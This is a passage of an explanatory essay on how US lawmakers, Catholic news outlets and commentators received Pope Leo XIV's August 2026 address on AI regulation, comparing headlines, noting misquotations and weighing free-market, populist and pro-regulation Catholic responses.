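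Evidence that lawmakers were responding to the August address in particular would be harder to find, because so much of the speech came from the encyclical. The best evidence would be a bill that took up one of the speech's few new requests, such as a guarantee that AI strengthens democratic institutions. Few other people are asking for that, so a sponsor who heard the address in the Clementine Hall would probably have got the idea there.

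The American response to Francis's environmental encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, suggests that Leo's influence will depend on whether AI becomes a party issue. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after its publication in June 2015 and did not find that it had raised overall concern about climate change. Among people who had heard of it, liberals were more concerned and conservatives less so, and conservative Catholics tended to discount the pope's credibility on the subject. By then most Americans had already adopted their parties' views on the climate.

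Party loyalty can outweigh Church teaching, even on abortion. In September 2021, Henry Cuellar of Texas was the only House Democrat to vote against a bill to protect abortion rights. Dozens of Catholic Democrats voted for it, although popes have condemned abortion far more often and forcefully than they have asked for AI regulation.

AI is not yet as partisan an issue as climate. Kim and Husted belong to different parties, as do Hawley and Warner, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. A Catholic legislator of either party can still follow most of the pope's requests without opposing their party, which gives Leo a better chance of influencing lawmakers than Francis had on climate. Trump's opposition to robust regulation could remove that advantage if Republicans come to treat support for strict AI laws as disloyal.

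Four months is a short time to expect new laws. Many American state legislatures don't normally meet in the autumn, and the next regular sessions in Nebraska and Minnesota begin in January 2027, as does the new Congress. If Sanders wants a bill on AI, or Adkins's study group has persuaded anyone to propose chatbot legislation again, the first drafts should appear then.

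## How did Catholic journalists and commentators receive the address?

Catholic journalists covered Leo XIV's August address quickly, mostly by quoting it. They chose different points for their headlines, and some left out the sentence in which he called for independent oversight. Hardly anyone published an opinion of the speech. Catholics have argued more about the call for regulation in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

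### What the headlines emphasized

Catholic outlets most often led with the family. Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, did so, as did Dedinsky's report for the agency Rome Reports, *Pope Leo XIV Warns Lawmakers about the Danger of AI to Families* (2026). So did The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV warns against AI eroding families and human dignity* and Ballivor Kildalkey's *Pope Leo to Catholic legislators*, a report on an Irish parish website that probably came from EWTN News. InfoVaticana's headline, *León XIV pide a los legisladores proteger el matrimonio y la familia* (2026), is about marriage and the family, but the summary under it begins with legislators' responsibility for AI.

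OSV News, which supplies many American Catholic papers, led with the common good and oversight, and the Catholic site Aleteia led with political responsibility. Fortune and Business Insider, which write for business readers, led with economic colonialism. The Italian Catholic agency SIR published two items two minutes apart, neither of which mentioned the family in its headline. The first, AgenSIR's *Leone XIV* (2026), was about AI that diminishes humanity, and the second about algorithms that decide who stays invisible.

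All of these points are in the speech. In the English text, Leo spent about 140 words on legislation and oversight, 110 on the family and 40 on poor countries' dependence on rich ones. Judged by length, OSV News chose the best main point. Editors who chose the family have some support too, because Leo used his firmest language there. Economic colonialism is the hardest to defend as the main point, since he gave it one clause and asked only for vigilance.

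Leo's full phrase was "ideological or economic colonialism". Fortune's article quotes all of it, but the headline kept only the economic half. The word "ideological" has a history among Catholics. In Manila in 2015, Pope Francis spoke of an "ideological colonization" aimed at destroying the family, and he later gave the example of a loan for schools that was conditional on teaching gender theory. An African legislator in the Clementine Hall could have heard Leo's phrase as a warning about chatbots that teach foreign views on sex and marriage. Someone who saw only Fortune's headline would more likely have thought of money and computing power.

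Editors at Catholic outlets framed the same OSV News report, by Arocho Esteves, differently. OSV published it under a headline about the common good. Angelus News, which belongs to the Archdiocese of Los Angeles, ran it as *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life* (2026). The Good Newsroom, the Archdiocese of New York's outlet, kept OSV's headline but added that Leo wanted AI "guided by conscience, not control".

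That last phrase is misleading because Leo asked for legal control of AI in the speech. He did ask for political authority guided by conscience, and he listed control among the marks of a new Tower of Babel, but he was criticizing control that obscures the human person. A New York Catholic who read only the subtitle could easily think the pope opposed regulation.

### Omissions and additions

Two outlets left out the sentence most useful to a legislator, which calls for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers guidance to Catholic lawmakers as they address AI* presents Leo's guidance in three long quotations. The second begins "Such oversight can operate at multiple levels", but omits the sentence that explains what "such" refers to. The Catholic Herald quotes the aims of sound legislation and then goes straight to technological dependence. Readers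 of either report would know that Leo wanted good laws, but not that he wanted an independent body to supervise AI.

Other coverage added to what Leo said. Dedinsky calls the family the "antidote", a word Leo didn't use. Her summary is loose but not unfair, because he offered "the civilization of love" as the alternative to a culture of power and called the family the first school of that civilization. *Pope Leo XIV warns AI could deepen technological dependence*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, puts "human-first" in quotation marks as the pope's own phrase, but it isn't in the address. The article also attributes to him a warning about control by a limited number of companies, which he gave in the encyclical but not in this passage.

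The most serious error is in Fortune. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*, writes that Leo said technology reduces contact between people and that this is lowering marriage and birth rates. The address contains neither claim. Gioino may have had another speech in mind, but she doesn't name one, and her next sentence quotes the address.

The mistake makes Leo easier to refute. American birth rates began falling around 2007, long before chatbots were widely used, so a critic could easily dismiss the claim wrongly attributed to him. Leo actually warned that AI must not be allowed to make family life precarious, which birth statistics can't disprove because it concerns what could happen.

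### Christopher Hale's reading

Hale appears to be the only named commentator, at least in English, to have judged the address itself. He writes the newsletter Letters from Leo, works as a political consultant and ran for Congress as a Democrat in Tennessee in 2020. He gave his views to Gioino in an interview rather than developing them in an essay. The shortage of commentary isn't very surprising, because the speech was short, it came in late August, and people who write about popes and AI had spent the early summer on the encyclical.

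Hale said the speech repeated the encyclical because "no one reads a 200-page encyclical", so popes reveal such documents in parts over weeks and months. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) gives the length as 83 pages, so Hale exaggerated, but few legislators will have read 83 pages either. If he is right about the method, Leo's omissions matter more, because a politician who knows the encyclical only through the August speech will not have seen its passages on age limits, slowing down, or the right to contest a machine's decision.

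He also thinks Leo is an unfamiliar kind of opponent for Silicon Valley because nobody can buy, indict or deport him. That is true, but "opponent" is too simple a word for the relationship. A report carried by PBS describes the Vatican's invitation to Anthropic to speak at the encyclical's launch as part of a decade-long effort at dialogue with the industry. A company can gain prestige by appearing beside a pope who criticizes its business, even if it doesn't change that business.

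Hale argued that religious language can bring left and right together. He described criticism of the AI industry as a "leftist critique" with marginal support, and said Leo's moral language makes it mainstream. As evidence, he cited the backlash against data centres, which he said came from all factions but lacked a common language.

Both sides of such an alliance could quote the address. A trade unionist could use the line about workers and the optimization of systems, and a social conservative could use the paragraph on marriage. But Leo didn't mention data centres to the legislators. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They seem to have done so without drawing on Leo's language, and their electricity bills may have been reason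 enough.

The pope's support can also make a cause look more partisan. The Fox News opinion article *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* opened by calling him a powerful new ally in "Bernie Sanders' war against AI". A conservative reader who trusts Fox more than the Vatican might think less of the pope without becoming more favorable to regulation. Shared language also doesn't settle policy, since the trade unionist and the social conservative could both denounce domination by algorithms but vote differently on whether a federal agency should approve new models.

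Hale's own headlines are more forceful than Leo's words. A week after the address, Hale (2026) wrote in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* that the pope had told governments to stop entrusting human lives to AI. Leo, speaking to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, had called it a serious problem that people were doing this.

### The free-market objection

Some Catholics doubt that more regulation is the right response to any new technology. The Acton Institute, an American think tank that makes a religious case for free markets, says in its core principles that government's main job is to maintain the rule of law and protect basic rights. It doesn't want the state to take over what people and associations can do freely. Applied to AI, this would mean that the state prosecutes fraud and courts award damages, but no official decides in advance which products may exist.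 On this view, officials know less than developers and customers about what a tool is good for, and a regulator with power over every model would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

Catholics who argue this way often rely on *Centesimus Annus*, the 1991 encyclical by John Paul II, the pope whom free-market Catholics most like to quote. It praised enterprise and warned that a state that does too much drains people's energy and multiplies public agencies. But the encyclical is also the best answer to their argument, because John Paul accepted the market economy only inside a "strong juridical framework" that puts it at the service of human freedom as a whole, and he said the state may step in when monopolies hold back development. Leo's phrase "robust legal frameworks" repeats John Paul's point about law in nearly the same words.

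The address also partly supports the objectors. Leo put creativity first among his aims and never said that a company should need permission before it releases a model, so a free-market Catholic can accept the whole speech and still oppose licensing. Opposing any standing supervisor would be much harder to reconcile with the speech, because Leo said independent oversight was "required", and courts that act after the damage don't provide it.

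George Weigel, John Paul II's American biographer, has long made a related objection to Vatican documents on economics. When Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority" in 2009, Weigel complained in National Review that nobody had explained how it would work. He blamed the passage on Vatican officials with too much faith in transnational government. Leo is open to the same complaint because he told the legislators that oversight could be international but has not described an institution that would provide it. The complaint applies more strongly to his statement in October that finding the right international institutions was the most urgent challenge.

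The complaint about detail is fair, but it doesn't show that international oversight is a bad idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants in many countries without governing any of them, and Benedict wanted the world authority he proposed to respect subsidiarity. In the August address, Leo asked for less than Benedict did. He listed the international level after the local and national ones and said only that oversight "can" operate there. A Catholic who shares Weigel's suspicion could support a national regulator and a treaty on inspections and still reject a world AI authority.

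### Common ground with the populist right

Devan Patel, a consultant who attended the encyclical's launch, makes the most developed case that American conservatives should welcome it, in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). He points to Leo's distrust of transhumanism (the hope of using technology to overcome human limits) and his view that displaced workers need meaningful work more than permanent assistance. Patel also thinks two proposals in Congress reflect the pope's concern for children. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give AI developers a duty of care towards minors, and the CHATBOT Act would strengthen parents' oversight.

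Others also see an overlap. New Lines Magazine reported in May that some conservative Catholics had endorsed Leo's scepticism toward unregulated technological power. The August address broadly fits Patel's argument, and its request to support parents is consistent with the aims of both bills.

Patel admits two differences, over military AI and over a deregulatory agenda that has benefited technology executives. He says neither is fatal "if the AI common ground remains in focus". The difference over deregulation is harder to set aside than he suggests, because it concerns whether to have robust legal frameworks at all. A White House that signed a law on children's chatbots while blocking other AI rules would satisfy the paragraph on the family but not the one on oversight.

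Patel also reads Leo as an ally against China, because the encyclical rejects the absorption of individuals and families by the state and warns about surveillance. He wants the United States to rally other nations so that the world doesn't run on Chinese technology. But in August Leo warned about poorer nations relying on wealthier ones, and he made no exception for American suppliers. A Zambian ministry that replaced a Chinese model with one from California would still depend on a wealthier country.

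Patel's advisory firm works between Washington, Silicon Valley and Rome, so he has a professional interest in good relations among them. His account of the agreement on children is still convincing, because anyone can check it against the text.

### Persuading the people who build AI

A different Catholic response is to look for allies inside the AI companies. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, the moral theologian Charles Camosy (2026) grants that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley but argues that many people at the AI laboratories share the Church's view of the human person. If he is right, the Church might achieve more by talking to engineers than by lobbying for laws against their employers.

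Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, offered some support for this at *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel on the encyclical. He said that when engineers decades out of college are asked which classes they remember, they often name ethics or religious studies. But remembering a class is weak evidence of good conduct, and even a conscientious engineer may have to ship a product by the date her manager promised investors.

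Leo's text supports both approaches. He told the legislators that a civilization of love would govern AI wisely "by cultivating hearts capable of charity, compassion and responsibility", which is close to Camosy's hope and is the best defense of The Good Newsroom's subtitle. But he had already said that legal frameworks and oversight were required, and in the encyclical he introduced that requirement by saying it was not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract. Good people in the laboratories might make a law work better, and some of them would probably welcome a rule that also bound their competitors.

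### Catholics who want stronger rules

The Jesuits who wrote to Congress in June and the bishops' lobbyists have made the institutional case for regulation. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, raised a more theological concern at the Council on Foreign Relations panel. AI systems now help decide who gets hired, who gets a loan and who seems capable of reform after a crime, based on a person's past behaviour or the behaviour of similar people. Baggot objected that this tempts society to define people by their past, when everyone can change.

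That is a serious charge for Catholics, since a religion built on repentance can't treat a prediction about someone as a final judgment. A statistician would reply that human parole boards and bank managers also judge people by their past, often less consistently. This is a good argument against banning such systems, but a weaker one against a right to put one's case to a person, which would let a former prisoner show what the data missed. A legislator who wants to act on Baggot's argument would do better to cite the encyclical, which asks for such a right, than the address.

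Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist on the same panel, had attended a meeting of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo. She said participants agreed that guardrails and accountability would probably require regulation, and she expected some people in the industry to object. She thought the rules might have to extend beyond deepfakes and harm to children to "whole-of-society approaches".

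In *Pope Leo, "Artificial Intelligence," and Catholic Social Teaching* (2026), Jessica Sun, a member of the young adult caucus of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi USA, gives a reason to be wary of anything that broad. She calls "AI" essentially a marketing term and thinks discussion becomes clearer when people talk about automating a specific task by statistical analysis of large amounts of data. This is too dismissive of current systems, because one general-purpose model can write software, draft a refusal letter and comfort a teenager, and a statute that listed tasks would always omit the newest one.

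Sun's argument is better as advice on drafting laws. Leo's complaints were clearest when he named a task, such as deciding who is seen, and vaguest when he spoke of "emerging technologies". A legislature could follow Sun's advice for lending, hiring and parole, where the task is known, and regulate general-purpose models separately.

People other than the pope will have to write rules that detailed, as they did after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. That encyclical was "more of a vision than a detailed plan", according to an essay in Fortune (2026). In England, G.K. Chesterton and Hilaire Belloc used it to argue for redistributing land and reviving guilds. In the United States, the priest and economist John A. Ryan argued for cooperatives. He helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913, 22 years after the encyclical, and later advised on the New Deal.
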